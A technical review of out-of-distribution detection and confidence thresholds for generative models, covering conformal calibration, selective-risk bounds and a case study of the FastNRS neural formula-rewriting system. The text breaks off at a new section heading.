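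In text, a more common problem is an output that is probable whatever the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a summarizer trained on BBC articles that often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. Suppose the first word has a probability of 0.2, and the three other words and the end marker have 0.98 each. The log-probabilities then have a sum of −1.69 and a mean of −0.34. A good summary of 25 tokens at 0.6 each has a sum of −12.8 and a mean of −0.51, so the stock phrase scores higher on both measures. In the paper's experiments, perplexity separated CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from BBC ones no better than chance.

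Repetition has a similar effect. Each copy of a phrase in the output makes the next copy easier to predict. If a generator writes ten tokens with probability 0.3 each, then repeats them for another 190 tokens with probability 0.99 each, the mean log-probability is −0.07, far better than the good summary's. The sum is −13.9, slightly worse than the good summary's, but only because the output is long.

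The score is therefore most likely to fall when the training outputs were varied and depended closely on the input, because many continuations remain possible when the input has less influence. It is likely to stay high when the training outputs include a common default, or when the unfamiliar input happens to contain a feature the network relies on. Someone can also deliberately choose inputs that keep the score high.

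### Ambiguity and missing data

The score may also fall for reasons other than an unfamiliar input. Valdenegro-Toro separates data (aleatoric) uncertainty from model (epistemic) uncertainty, much as Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity from novelty. Measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler gives slightly different values, which is data uncertainty. A classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat will fail on many cats because of model uncertainty, which more pictures of cats would reduce.

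To estimate the two separately, researchers use an ensemble of networks trained on the same task:

H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + disagreement

H is the Shannon entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 choice and 0 for certainty. If two networks both give each of two outputs a probability of 0.5, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0 and the case is ambiguous. If one network gives the outputs 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives the reverse, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has only 0.08 bits. The difference, 0.92 bits, is disagreement, which indicates missing data.

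A single generator's log-probability would indicate near certainty in the second example, whichever of the two networks the system used. In the first example, it would be low even for a familiar input.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this mismatch is a problem for any detector that relies on the features or confidence of a network trained only on familiar data.

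OOD detection is meant to establish whether an input came from a different distribution. A network trained to tell known classes apart learns the features that help with this, and its training does not encourage it to learn others. To test whether the features might still contain the missing information, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real detector never has. Even with the largest image model, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on the hardest test set.

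A network's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, not where the input came from. This uncertainty can be high for familiar inputs. Networks were uncertain about photographs that showed several objects from the training classes, and confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Uncertainty can also be low for unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. Across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar images, using the largest softmax probability to detect the unfamiliar images gave an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

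They conclude that no refinement of the score can remove these errors, and that the usual remedies do not address the cause. Comparing the predictions of several networks measures uncertainty due to missing data, but with unlimited familiar data the networks would all make the same predictions, and unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In one experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only for inputs similar to the examples in that class. Training a network to be uncertain on a collection of outliers improved detection on most test sets, but lowered accuracy by over 10% on harmlessly altered versions of familiar images.

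The critique is strong as a claim about guarantees, but it describes typical performance less consistently because error rates depended heavily on the model. On unfamiliar images chosen to resemble the training set, FPR95 was 83% for a small network and 56% for the largest one.

The main reply is that a system may only need to know whether its output is wrong, not where the input came from. Li and colleagues themselves accept that many applications should handle mild shifts, such as scans from a different hospital, rather than flag them. Ren and colleagues want a summarizer to work on articles from new publishers and to abstain only where the summary is likely to be poor.

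Whether accepting an unfamiliar input is a failure depends on the goal, as one of the critique's experiments shows. The language model BART had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted 96% of pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than chance. The caption pairs pose the same task with the same three labels, so accepting them does no harm if the judgments are right. The threshold also accepted 83% of pairs from a question-answering dataset, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The three labels do not fit that task, so accepting these pairs is a failure.

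The reply therefore covers new inputs that the network can get right, but it does not help with the dogs classified as trucks, where the output is wrong and the confidence is high.

The argument probably applies less strongly to generators with long, detailed outputs. A translation model has to use nearly every word of its input, while a classifier that separates cars from trucks can ignore most of the picture. A module with only a few possible outputs is more like the classifier.

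### Modelling the input directly

One alternative is to train a second model to estimate p(x) and reject inputs to which it assigns low probability, but this also fails in some cases. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.39, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. Each image has 3,072 color values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favor of the unfamiliar pictures. Two other types of model gave the same ranking. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher probability to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

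*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that unfamiliar data is particularly likely to score higher than the training data when it is simpler. Stock phrases raise p(y | x) in a similar way, because simple, predictable text gets a high probability even when it is out of place.

One response is to reject inputs with unusually high probability as well as those with unusually low probability. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) develops such a test. The test failed for a model trained on celebrity faces because CIFAR-10 images had probabilities closer to the typical value than new faces did.

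Li and colleagues argue that p(x) alone is also the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), so it matters how common the input is among OOD data. In their example, familiar numbers follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar numbers follow one centered on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers rejects values far from 0 in either direction and gets an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centered far below 0 rejects only high values and gets 0.92.

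A language model that processes its input as ordinary text can estimate p(x) without a second model, because it also computes a probability for each input token. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used the perplexity of a statement to measure how unfamiliar its wording was. For a model with public training data, this perplexity correlated strongly with how often the statement's word sequences occurred in that data. They made true and false statements less familiar by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them. As perplexity rose, the probability the model gave to the answer "true" became a worse guide to which statements were true. The perplexity of the input can therefore give some warning that unfamiliar wording has made the model's confidence less informative.

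Likelihood ratios address the problem of simple inputs. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to recognize DNA from bacteria that were missing from the training data. They found that the probability of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the bases G and C, a general property that says little about which bacterium it comes from. They therefore trained a background model on copies of the training data with randomly changed letters. The changes destroy the specific patterns but keep the general statistics. The score is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

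LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Suppose a familiar sequence has a log-probability of −300 under the main model and −330 under the background model, and a simple unfamiliar sequence has −250 and −252. The main model alone ranks the unfamiliar sequence higher. Subtracting the background log-probability gives log-likelihood ratios of 30 for the familiar sequence and 2 for the unfamiliar one, which correctly ranks the familiar sequence higher.

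| Training data and unfamiliar data | AUROC with p(x) | AUROC with the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, handwritten digits | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Known bacteria, later discovered bacteria | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The gain was much smaller for bacteria, where the familiar and unfamiliar classes are closely related. The method assumes that both models capture the general statistics equally well. The researchers chose how many letters to change by using some unfamiliar examples, different from those in the final test.

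For a generator's output, the same subtraction is log p(y | x) − log p(y), where log p(y) is the log-probability of the output without the input. "All images are copyrighted" is about equally probable with and without the article, so the difference is near zero, while a specific summary is far more probable with the article. For the module that always answers "0", the difference is zero on every input, familiar or not.

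## Setting the threshold from scores on known data

A system's builders rarely know which unfamiliar inputs it will receive, but they usually have many familiar examples. They can use these to choose a threshold that rejects only a small share of familiar inputs.

### Reading the threshold off sorted scores

The builders first run the generator on familiar examples that it did not see in training, with the same decoding rule and temperature as in normal use. They record the score of each output and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Then they choose a false-rejection rate α that they can tolerate. With n scores, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where

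k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 scores and a tolerated rate of 1%, α(n + 1) is 10.01, so k is 10 and the threshold is the 10th smallest score.

The builders need to score the generator's own outputs rather than the examples' reference answers, because in use the system will score only its own outputs.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express this rule as a statistical test. The p-value of a new input x with score s(x) is

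p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1)

If three of the 1,000 held-out scores are at or below the new one, the p-value is 4/1001, or about 0.004. Rejecting an output x whenever its p-value p(x) is at most α gives the same decisions as the threshold.

The rule limits false rejections if the held-out scores and the fresh score are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. A fresh score below the k-th smallest held-out score is one of the k lowest among all n + 1 scores. Under exchangeability, the fresh score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability of a false rejection is k/(n + 1), or less if some scores are tied. In the example, it is at most 10/1001, just under 1%.

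The proof does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the generator. It holds even for a useless score, which would reject about 1% of familiar inputs and perhaps only 1% of unfamiliar ones.

Exchangeability can easily fail in practice. If the held-out weather bulletins are all from summer, winter bulletins may score lower, and the system would then reject more than 1% of them. If 1,000 held-out sentences come from only 20 documents, the scores within each document are probably similar, so a sentence from a new document is not exchangeable with them.

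The bound also holds only on average over all familiar inputs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 held-out outputs are long, and 8 of the 10 lowest summed log-probabilities belong to long outputs. The rule then rejects about 8% of long outputs and 0.2% of short ones. Separate thresholds for long and short outputs would bring the two rates closer together, but each threshold needs its own held-out scores.

### Scores from the training set

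Scores on training examples are a poor basis for the threshold, even though these examples are plentiful. Training adjusts the network to make their outputs more probable, so their scores run high and are not exchangeable with scores on fresh examples. DeVries and Taylor (2018) report in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* that large image classifiers trained on small datasets commonly learned to label every training image correctly.

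Setting the threshold from training scores can reject far more familiar inputs than intended. Suppose scores on training examples follow a bell curve with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and scores on fresh familiar examples follow the same curve centered on −3. The lowest 1% of training scores lie below −4.33, but about 9% of fresh familiar scores do too, so the system rejects nine times as many familiar inputs as intended. Rejecting only 1% of them requires a threshold of −5.33. The mistake is easy to miss in a test that uses only unfamiliar inputs, because a threshold that is too high also rejects more of those.

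The gap between scores on training examples and scores on unseen ones is probably small if the network saw each example once in a very large training set, and larger if it went through a small set many times. The simplest remedy is to keep some examples out of training and use them only to set the threshold. If the builders also used a validation set to choose between versions of the network, its scores have a milder form of the same bias.

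If data is scarce, cross-fitting uses every example both for training and for setting the threshold. The builders split the data into five parts and train five generators, each on four of the parts. Each generator then scores the part left out of its training, and the builders pool the scores. These generators have less training data than the final one, so their scores are probably a little low. The ranking argument also no longer applies exactly, because the final generator, a different network, scores new inputs. Bates and colleagues use a single held-out set, which takes the least computation and is necessary for their stronger bounds.

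Some builders choose a threshold by eye. *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (2025) describes a system that simplifies formulas and whose thresholds were chosen from the distribution of scores on training samples. The paper plots these scores as histograms with a logarithmic vertical axis, which keeps a bar of 10 scores visible beside one of 20,000.

If a histogram shows a wide gap between the main group of scores and a few stray ones, the threshold can go almost anywhere in the gap. Without a gap, the choice depends on the width of the bars and the viewer's judgment. The builders can still estimate the false-rejection rate by counting the held-out scores at or below the threshold, but the estimate may be too low if they used the same scores to choose the threshold. Bates and colleagues solve this with a bound that holds for every possible threshold at once. For example,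 if 24 of 1,000 held-out scores lie at or below the chosen threshold, the true false-rejection rate is at most 3.8%, with 90% confidence.

### Small samples, long tails and bad examples

The 10/1001 bound is an average over all the held-out sets the builders might have drawn, and one particular set may give a threshold that is too high or too low. For continuous scores, the actual false-rejection rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For a tolerated rate of 1%, this gives the following ranges:

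| Held-out scores | Threshold | Range of the actual rate in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | smallest score | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 10th smallest | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 100th smallest | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The relative spread is roughly 1/√k, so precision depends on the number of held-out scores in the tail, not just on the size of the set. A tolerated rate of 10% is easier to meet because more scores fall in the tail, but with 100 scores the actual rate still exceeds 15% about once in 18 times. For a tolerated rate of 1%, k is zero with fewer than 99 scores, so no threshold based on the sample can guarantee that rate.

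Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so their distribution often has a long lower tail. A rule that assumes a normal distribution then rejects too much known data. Suppose the negative log-probability follows an exponential distribution with mean 5 and therefore standard deviation 5. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean would reject 1% of them. With the exponential distribution, that threshold is −16.6 and rejects 3.6%, while a threshold of −23.0 would reject 1%. Sorting the scores and reading off the 1% point avoids this error because it doesn't assume a particular distribution.

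A long tail also makes the threshold fall further when the tolerated rate is reduced. In the same example, lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the threshold from −23.0 to −34.5, so every unfamiliar input that scores between the two now passes.

Bad examples in the held-out set have a similar effect. Suppose the 20 lowest scores among 1,000 examples belong to examples that are truncated or in the wrong language. A threshold set at the 10th lowest score then falls among the bad examples, and the system will accept about half of such inputs. Wrong labels do not directly affect the scores of the generator's own outputs. But if the builders score the reference answers instead, a wrong reference can get an extremely low score and lower the threshold.

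Reading the 50 lowest-scoring examples takes little time and often reveals such problems. However, the builders should not remove an example just because its score is low, since the remaining scores would no longer represent the familiar inputs the system will receive. A rule such as "remove truncated inputs" is safe if the system also applies it to new inputs.

### Why familiar data cannot limit false acceptances

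For a threshold θ, the false-acceptance rate is

P(s(x) ≥ θ | x is OOD)

Familiar data determines θ but gives no information about how unfamiliar inputs score. With the threshold of −5.33 from the bell-curve example, and unfamiliar scores with a standard deviation of 1, the system accepts 0.4% of unfamiliar inputs if their scores are centered on −8 and 97% if they are centered on −3.5. The held-out sample is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart, however large it is.

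Measured false-acceptance rates also vary widely. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) measured FPR95 for a summarizer trained on BBC articles. With perplexity as the score, the system wrongly accepted 47% of chat dialogues, 48% of Reddit posts, 78% of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and 79% of articles from other news publishers.

With a sample of unfamiliar inputs, the builders can measure false acceptances and choose the threshold that best balances them against false rejections. The result only holds for inputs like those in the sample. When no such sample exists, DeVries and Taylor suggest using familiar held-out examples that the network gets wrong, and choosing the threshold that best separates them from the ones it gets right.

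They tested this on three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with a mixture of unrelated photographs as the unfamiliar inputs. They measured the average of the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates. When the score was the largest softmax probability, this average was 11.6% to 12.4% with thresholds chosen on real unfamiliar images, and 11.8% to 12.5% with thresholds chosen on the substitute. The substitute thresholds were higher in every test, so they rejected more of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

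A threshold set from scores on known data works if outputs for unfamiliar inputs score about as low as mistakes on familiar ones, or lower. It would fail for the translation models that copied French sentences with high confidence, because a threshold based on their ordinary mistakes would accept the copied sentences.

The share of rejections that are correct also depends on how many OOD inputs arrive and how many of them the system catches. If 10,000 inputs arrive in a day and only 20 are OOD, a 1% false-rejection rate produces about 100 false alarms. Even if the system catches all 20, only about one rejection in six is correct.

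Bates and colleagues address this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter cut-off for a whole batch of m inputs. It finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m, then rejects the r inputs with the smallest p-values. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected share of familiar inputs among the rejected ones is at most α. This guarantee holds even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out scores.

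The procedure needs a large held-out set, because no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 held-out scores, 10,000 inputs and α = 10%, it rejects nothing unless at least 100 p-values are very small, so it would probably miss all 20 OOD inputs. With 100,000 held-out scores, it can reject a single input that scores below all of them.

### Thresholds that limit errors

If catching wrong outputs matters more than catching unfamiliar inputs, the builders can set the threshold using outputs already labelled right or wrong. One option is to weigh the harm of an error against the harm of a rejection, as Chow did. Davidov and colleagues stop a language model mid-answer when its estimated chance of success falls below the value they place on abstaining. Their method needs an estimator trained to predict that chance, because a log-probability does not provide it.

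Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a maximum selective risk r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. Their algorithm sorts m labelled examples by score and runs a binary search over the thresholds. At each step, it counts the accepted examples, a, and the errors among them, e. It then finds an upper bound b on the true selective risk by solving

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(a, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵃ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

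where C(a, j) is the number of ways to choose j of a examples. The left side is the probability of e or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. The division on the right allows for the several thresholds that the search tries. If b is below r*, the search moves to a lower threshold and accepts more; otherwise, it moves to a higher one.

With 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 5%, the search takes ten steps and the right side is 0.005. If a threshold accepts 500 examples with 10 errors, the observed risk is 2%, but the bound is about 4.2%. Even with no errors among the 500, the bound is 1.05%, so a 1% target cannot be guaranteed at that coverage.

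In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images and δ = 0.1%. With a 1% target, the error rate on separate test images was 0.92%. The guarantee holds even if the classifier or score is weak, but coverage falls. On CIFAR-100, with a 2% target, the system answered only 21% of test images.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that a binary search can miss a threshold that meets the target, because selective risk does not always fall as the threshold rises. The ten invented cases in the background section are an example. The algorithm also returns the bound b for its final threshold, and users need to check that b is below r*.

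Their own method avoids the problem by measuring a different risk. An output has a loss of 1 if the system gives it and it is wrong, and a loss of 0 if it is right or the system abstains. The average loss over all queries can only fall or stay the same as the threshold rises. The method takes the lowest threshold λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where L(λ) is the average loss on n labelled examples. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the next answer is wrong. With 1,000 examples and α = 5%, the threshold can let through at most 49 wrong answers.

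If the labelled examples and the new query are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new query is at most α. With α = 0.05, this is much weaker than a 5% limit on selective risk. Suppose the system answers 200 of 1,000 queries and gets 49 of them wrong. The average loss over all queries is 4.9%, but 24.5% of the answers users see are wrong.

The 5% limit is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. For the set actually used, a standard inequality guarantees with 95% confidence only that the risk is at most 8.8%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also use tighter inequalities, which give a lower figure when errors are rare.

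One study tested several scores with Google's Gemini Pro. On trivia questions with short answers, log-probability did about as well as a score that counted how many sampled answers agreed. On a dataset with many long answers, log-probability made the system abstain considerably more often at the same limit on risk.

These guarantees depend on how accurately the responses are graded. In a hand-checked sample of 100 responses to the questions with longer answers, grading by word overlap (F1) made 45 mistakes and a language-model grader made 4. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the rate measured by the language-model grader.

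Both methods assume that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones, so their guarantees do not cover OOD inputs. Suppose a system has a selective risk of 2% on familiar inputs. If inputs from a new source then account for 20% of the accepted outputs, and 30% of those outputs are wrong, the overall risk rises to 7.6%. The threshold stays fixed, and the increase goes undetected unless someone checks new outputs.

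With the quantile threshold, a shift that lowers scores raises the share of rejected inputs. If this share climbs from 1% to 5%, the inputs have probably changed. A shift that leaves the scores high does not raise this share, so it gives no warning.

### Updating the threshold from feedback

A system can adjust its threshold while it is in use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) does this with feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without needing the correct answer. Its algorithm keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds and draws one at random for each question, favoring those with high weights. It then lowers the weights of thresholds that would have led to bad results.

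A wrong answer has a loss close to 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and an abstention has a loss slightly above the target risk α. The user's reaction to one answer gives information about many thresholds. If the user marks an answer wrong, every threshold at or below that answer's score would have led to the same mistake. If the system abstains, every threshold above the score would also have led it to abstain, but nobody learns whether the withheld answer was right.

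The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, even if an opponent chooses each one after seeing how the system behaved on earlier ones, so it does not require exchangeability. With high probability, the selective risk over the whole sequence exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of questions, provided the system does not almost always abstain. The convergence is slow. For 60,000 questions and 95% confidence, the formula allows an excess of about 5 percentage points if the system answers everything, and more if it often abstains.

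Lee and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 on mixtures of two question sets, using agreement between sampled answers as the score and another language model to supply the feedback. The selective risk was 7.0% when the harder set made up 20% of 60,000 questions, and 13.8% when it made up 80%. The second figure is above the 10% target but within what the guarantee allows.

The guarantee applies to the sequence as a whole, not to each kind of question. In the mixtures tested, 16% to 21% of answers to the harder questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for the easier ones. A small group of unfamiliar inputs can therefore have a high error rate while the overall risk stays on target.

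## The check inside a modular system: learned formula rewriting

When a generator is one module in a larger system, another part builds on its output, so one wrong output can spoil every later step. A log-probability threshold can stop some wrong outputs before later steps use them. Flavio Petruzzellis, Alberto Testolin and Alessandro Sperduti of the University of Padova use such a threshold in the Fast Neural Rewriting System (FastNRS), which simplifies nested formulas. They describe the system in *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*.

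### Simplifying formulas one leaf at a time

In the formula (12+(3−(4+5))), only (4+5) can be calculated immediately, because both of its arguments are plain values, which makes it a leaf formula. Replacing it with its value gives a shorter formula with a new leaf, and repeating this reduces the whole formula to a single value. The replacement rules form a term rewriting system, which is convergent if the rules never loop and give the same final result whatever order they are applied in.

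FastNRS learns the rules for four tasks:

| Task | Operations | Example leaf | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | AND, OR, NOT | (b AND False) | False |
| ListOps | minimum, maximum, sum modulo 10 | [SUM 5 4] | 9 |
| Arithmetic | sum, difference, product, modulo 100 | (52×57) | 64 |
| Algebra | sum and difference of like terms | (−7axy+47axy) | 40axy |

A conventional program can solve all four tasks without error. The researchers use them to test whether networks that learn from shallow formulas can solve deeper ones. *A Hybrid System for Systematic Generalization in Simple Arithmetic Problems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2023) had already shown that a model can learn substitution rules from the simplest arithmetic formulas and apply them repeatedly to nested ones. FastNRS was trained on formulas with up to three levels of nesting and tested on formulas with up to six, or 12 for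 Logic.

### One formula, three modules

The first module, the Selector, labels each token of the formula as inside or outside a leaf, and the system extracts each run of inside tokens as a string. Two design choices help the Selector handle long formulas. In each layer, a token's representation depends only on the token itself and its direct neighbors. The Selector also samples the tokens' position numbers at random from a large range and sorts them, so high position numbers occur even in short training formulas.

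The Solver is the generator. It takes one leaf and writes its value character by character. If it receives a lone value such as 9, it writes a special symbol, ω, to signal that the work is finished.

The Combiner is a function with no learned parts. It takes the Solver's answer and the answer's sequence log-probability. If the log-probability reaches a threshold θ, the Combiner replaces the leaf in the formula with the answer. Otherwise, it leaves the formula unchanged.

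The example formula takes three replacements and a final call that ends the process:

| Pass | Formula | Leaf | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12+(3−(4+5))) | (4+5) | 9 |
| 2 | (12+(3−9)) | (3−9) | −6 |
| 3 | (12+−6) | (12+−6) | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | ω |

Suppose the Solver gives the character "9" a probability of 0.98 and the end of the answer 0.99 in the first pass. The score is −0.03, well above the Arithmetic threshold of −2, so the Combiner makes the replacement.

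Many formulas have several leaves, which FastNRS processes in the same pass. In ((52×57)+(−74+77)), the Solver should answer 64 and 3. If the 64 scores −2.5 and the 3 scores −0.01, only the 3 reaches the threshold. The formula becomes ((52×57)+3), and the Solver tries the rejected leaf again in the next pass. If no answer in a pass reaches the threshold, the system halts and returns nothing.

The check does not cover ω, because the algorithm tests for this symbol before it uses the score. If the Selector wrongly marks only the 5 in (4+5), the Solver will probably answer ω, and the system will return the unfinished formula even if the score is very low. This mistake is easy to recognize because the result is not a single value.

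### Familiar leaves in an unfamiliar formula

An arithmetic formula with six levels can contain 63 operations, while one with three levels can contain seven. The deeper formula is OOD for the system as a whole, and the Selector has to handle its length. The Solver receives only a leaf such as (4+5), which is the same string at any depth. Every correctly cut leaf is in-distribution for the Solver, so its score should not depend on the depth of the formula.

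The check is meant to catch leaves that the Selector cuts out wrongly, which a single wrong label can cause. If the Selector marks both leaves in ((52×57)+(−74+77)) and the plus sign between them, the system cuts out (52×57)+(−74+77) as a single string. The Solver's training data contains only valid leaves and single values, so this string is OOD. The researchers expect such strings to get a low score because they think the score reflects how far a string is from the valid leaves in the training data.

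The score could still stay high. Every leaf in the Solver's arithmetic training data has parentheses in the same places, so they carry no information. A Solver that has learned to ignore them would answer 9 to "4+5)" as confidently as to "(4+5)". The Combiner would then produce (12+(3−(9)), which lacks a closing parenthesis, and no rule in the system can repair it.

For formulas, a short parser could determine with certainty whether a string is a valid leaf. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of safeguard in general terms, as an explicit layer that checks proposed outputs against a formal specification and can repair or reject them. FastNRS deliberately has no symbolic solver or similar component, so it relies on the score instead. Such a score is more useful in tasks where nobody can write down what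 a valid input looks like.

### Four very different thresholds

The researchers set each task's threshold from the distribution of the Solver's scores on training samples, which tend to be higher than its scores on new examples. The last column below is calculated from the published numbers of training steps and samples, with 512 samples per step.

| Task | Threshold | Joint probability | Unique training samples | Average uses of each sample |
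|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.005 | 0.995 | 155 | 33,000 |
| Arithmetic | −2 | 0.135 | 30,510 | 1,700 |
| Algebra | −3 | 0.050 | 18,992 | 1,100 |
| ListOps | −6 | 0.0025 | 22,158 | 230 |

The paper does not explain why the thresholds differ so much, but the most likely reason is that some Solvers learned their samples more thoroughly than others. With 155 samples and tens of thousands of repetitions, the Logic Solver can almost memorize its training set, so that every score is close to zero and even a slight drop is unusual. The ListOps Solver trained on each sample far fewer times, which probably left a longer tail of low scores on valid leaves, and the threshold has to lie below most of that tail. The thresholds follow the same order as the number of repetitions, but four tasks are too few to establish the cause, and the tasks also differ in difficulty.

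Answer length may explain part of the gap between Arithmetic and Algebra, because an Algebra answer such as 40axy has more characters than an Arithmetic answer such as 64, and each character can lower the summed log-probability. Length cannot explain why ListOps has the lowest threshold, since every ListOps answer is a single digit.

The ListOps threshold of −6 is so low that the check may hardly ever reject anything. A Solver that gave all ten digits equal probability would score −2.3 and pass. The most probable of V tokens has a probability of at least 1/V, so if the Solver always selects the most probable token, a one-token answer can score below −6 only if the vocabulary has more than 403 tokens. ListOps formulas need only a few dozen characters at most. The check could still reject an answer if the Solver also gave the end of the answer a very low probability, or if it wrote a long string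 of improbable characters.

The Logic threshold is stricter. If the answer "False" takes five character tokens and an end marker, the geometric mean of their probabilities must be at least 0.9992. A valid leaf that was missing from the training set might fail this test, though this probably happens rarely, given FastNRS's high accuracy on Logic.

The doctoral thesis *Algorithmic reasoning in large language models and neuro-symbolic architectures* (Petruzzellis, 2024) gives the same four thresholds for a version of FastNRS that learns all four tasks with one set of modules. That version's Solver is larger and was trained differently, so its scores on the same leaves will differ, and a threshold that suits one version may be too strict or too lenient for the other.

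### An earlier system that compares candidates

*A Neural Rewriting System to Solve Algorithmic Problems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2024) presented the Neural Rewriting System (NRS), a slower design that FastNRS replaced a year later. The NRS uses log-probability differently from FastNRS. Its Selector is a generator that writes out the leaf as text, so it can write a leaf that does not occur in the formula. To reduce this risk, the NRS samples up to 1,000 candidate leaves and computes two numbers for each.

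The first is the confidence, which is the joint probability of the candidate's tokens. The other is the agreement score:

agreement = (most tokens that match at any one position in the formula) / (number of tokens in the candidate)

For the formula (12+(3−(4+5))), the candidate (4+6) has an agreement of 4/5, because four of its five tokens match when it is aligned with (4+5). The NRS selects the most confident candidate with an agreement of exactly 1, and it halts if there is none. Suppose the Selector samples (4+6) with confidence 0.5, (4+5) with 0.3 and the fragment "3−(4" with 0.05. The NRS discards (4+6) despite its higher confidence and selects (4+5). The fragment also has an agreement of 1, since it occurs in the formula, and the NRS would select it if (4+5) were not among the candidates.

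The confidence only ranks candidates here, so there is no minimum. A candidate with a joint probability of 0.001 is selected if every other exact match has a lower one. FastNRS needs an absolute threshold because it has only one answer for each leaf and nothing to compare it with.

Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that the right leaf is among them. If each sample independently has a 1% chance of being right, at least one is right 10% of the time with 10 samples, 63% with 100 and almost always with 1,000. In the experiments, 10 samples worked particularly badly on algebraic formulas and on deeply nested formulas of the other kinds. Using 100 or 1,000 helped considerably, except on the deepest arithmetic and algebraic formulas.

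For long formulas, the NRS adds dynamic windowing, which removes different amounts from the start of the formula, generates candidates from each shortened version, and again selects the most confident exact match. This works because the Selector is trained to find the last leaf, which usually remains after the cut. Dynamic windowing greatly reduced errors on the deepest formulas.

To decide when to apply dynamic windowing, Petruzzellis and colleagues plotted the Selector's average confidence against formula length. Confidence stayed close to its usual level for formulas somewhat longer than any in training, then dropped considerably for much longer ones. The drop is direct evidence that a generator's joint probability can fall on unfamiliar inputs. Output length probably had little to do with it, because the Selector writes only one short leaf however long the formula is.

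Confidence was also lower for very short arithmetic and algebraic formulas, although the training data included them. The researchers suspect that the Selector had too few different examples, because there are far fewer possible short formulas than long ones. A fixed threshold on this score might therefore have rejected some of the easiest inputs along with the hardest.

Sampling takes a lot of compute. With 1,000 candidates per step, the NRS must generate 63,000 sequences to evaluate a formula with 63 operations. FastNRS can solve all the current leaves in one pass, so six passes may be enough for the same formula. On the same type of GPU, the NRS took about eight hours to process the 600 arithmetic test formulas, while FastNRS took 50 seconds.

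### Accuracy and errors on deeper formulas

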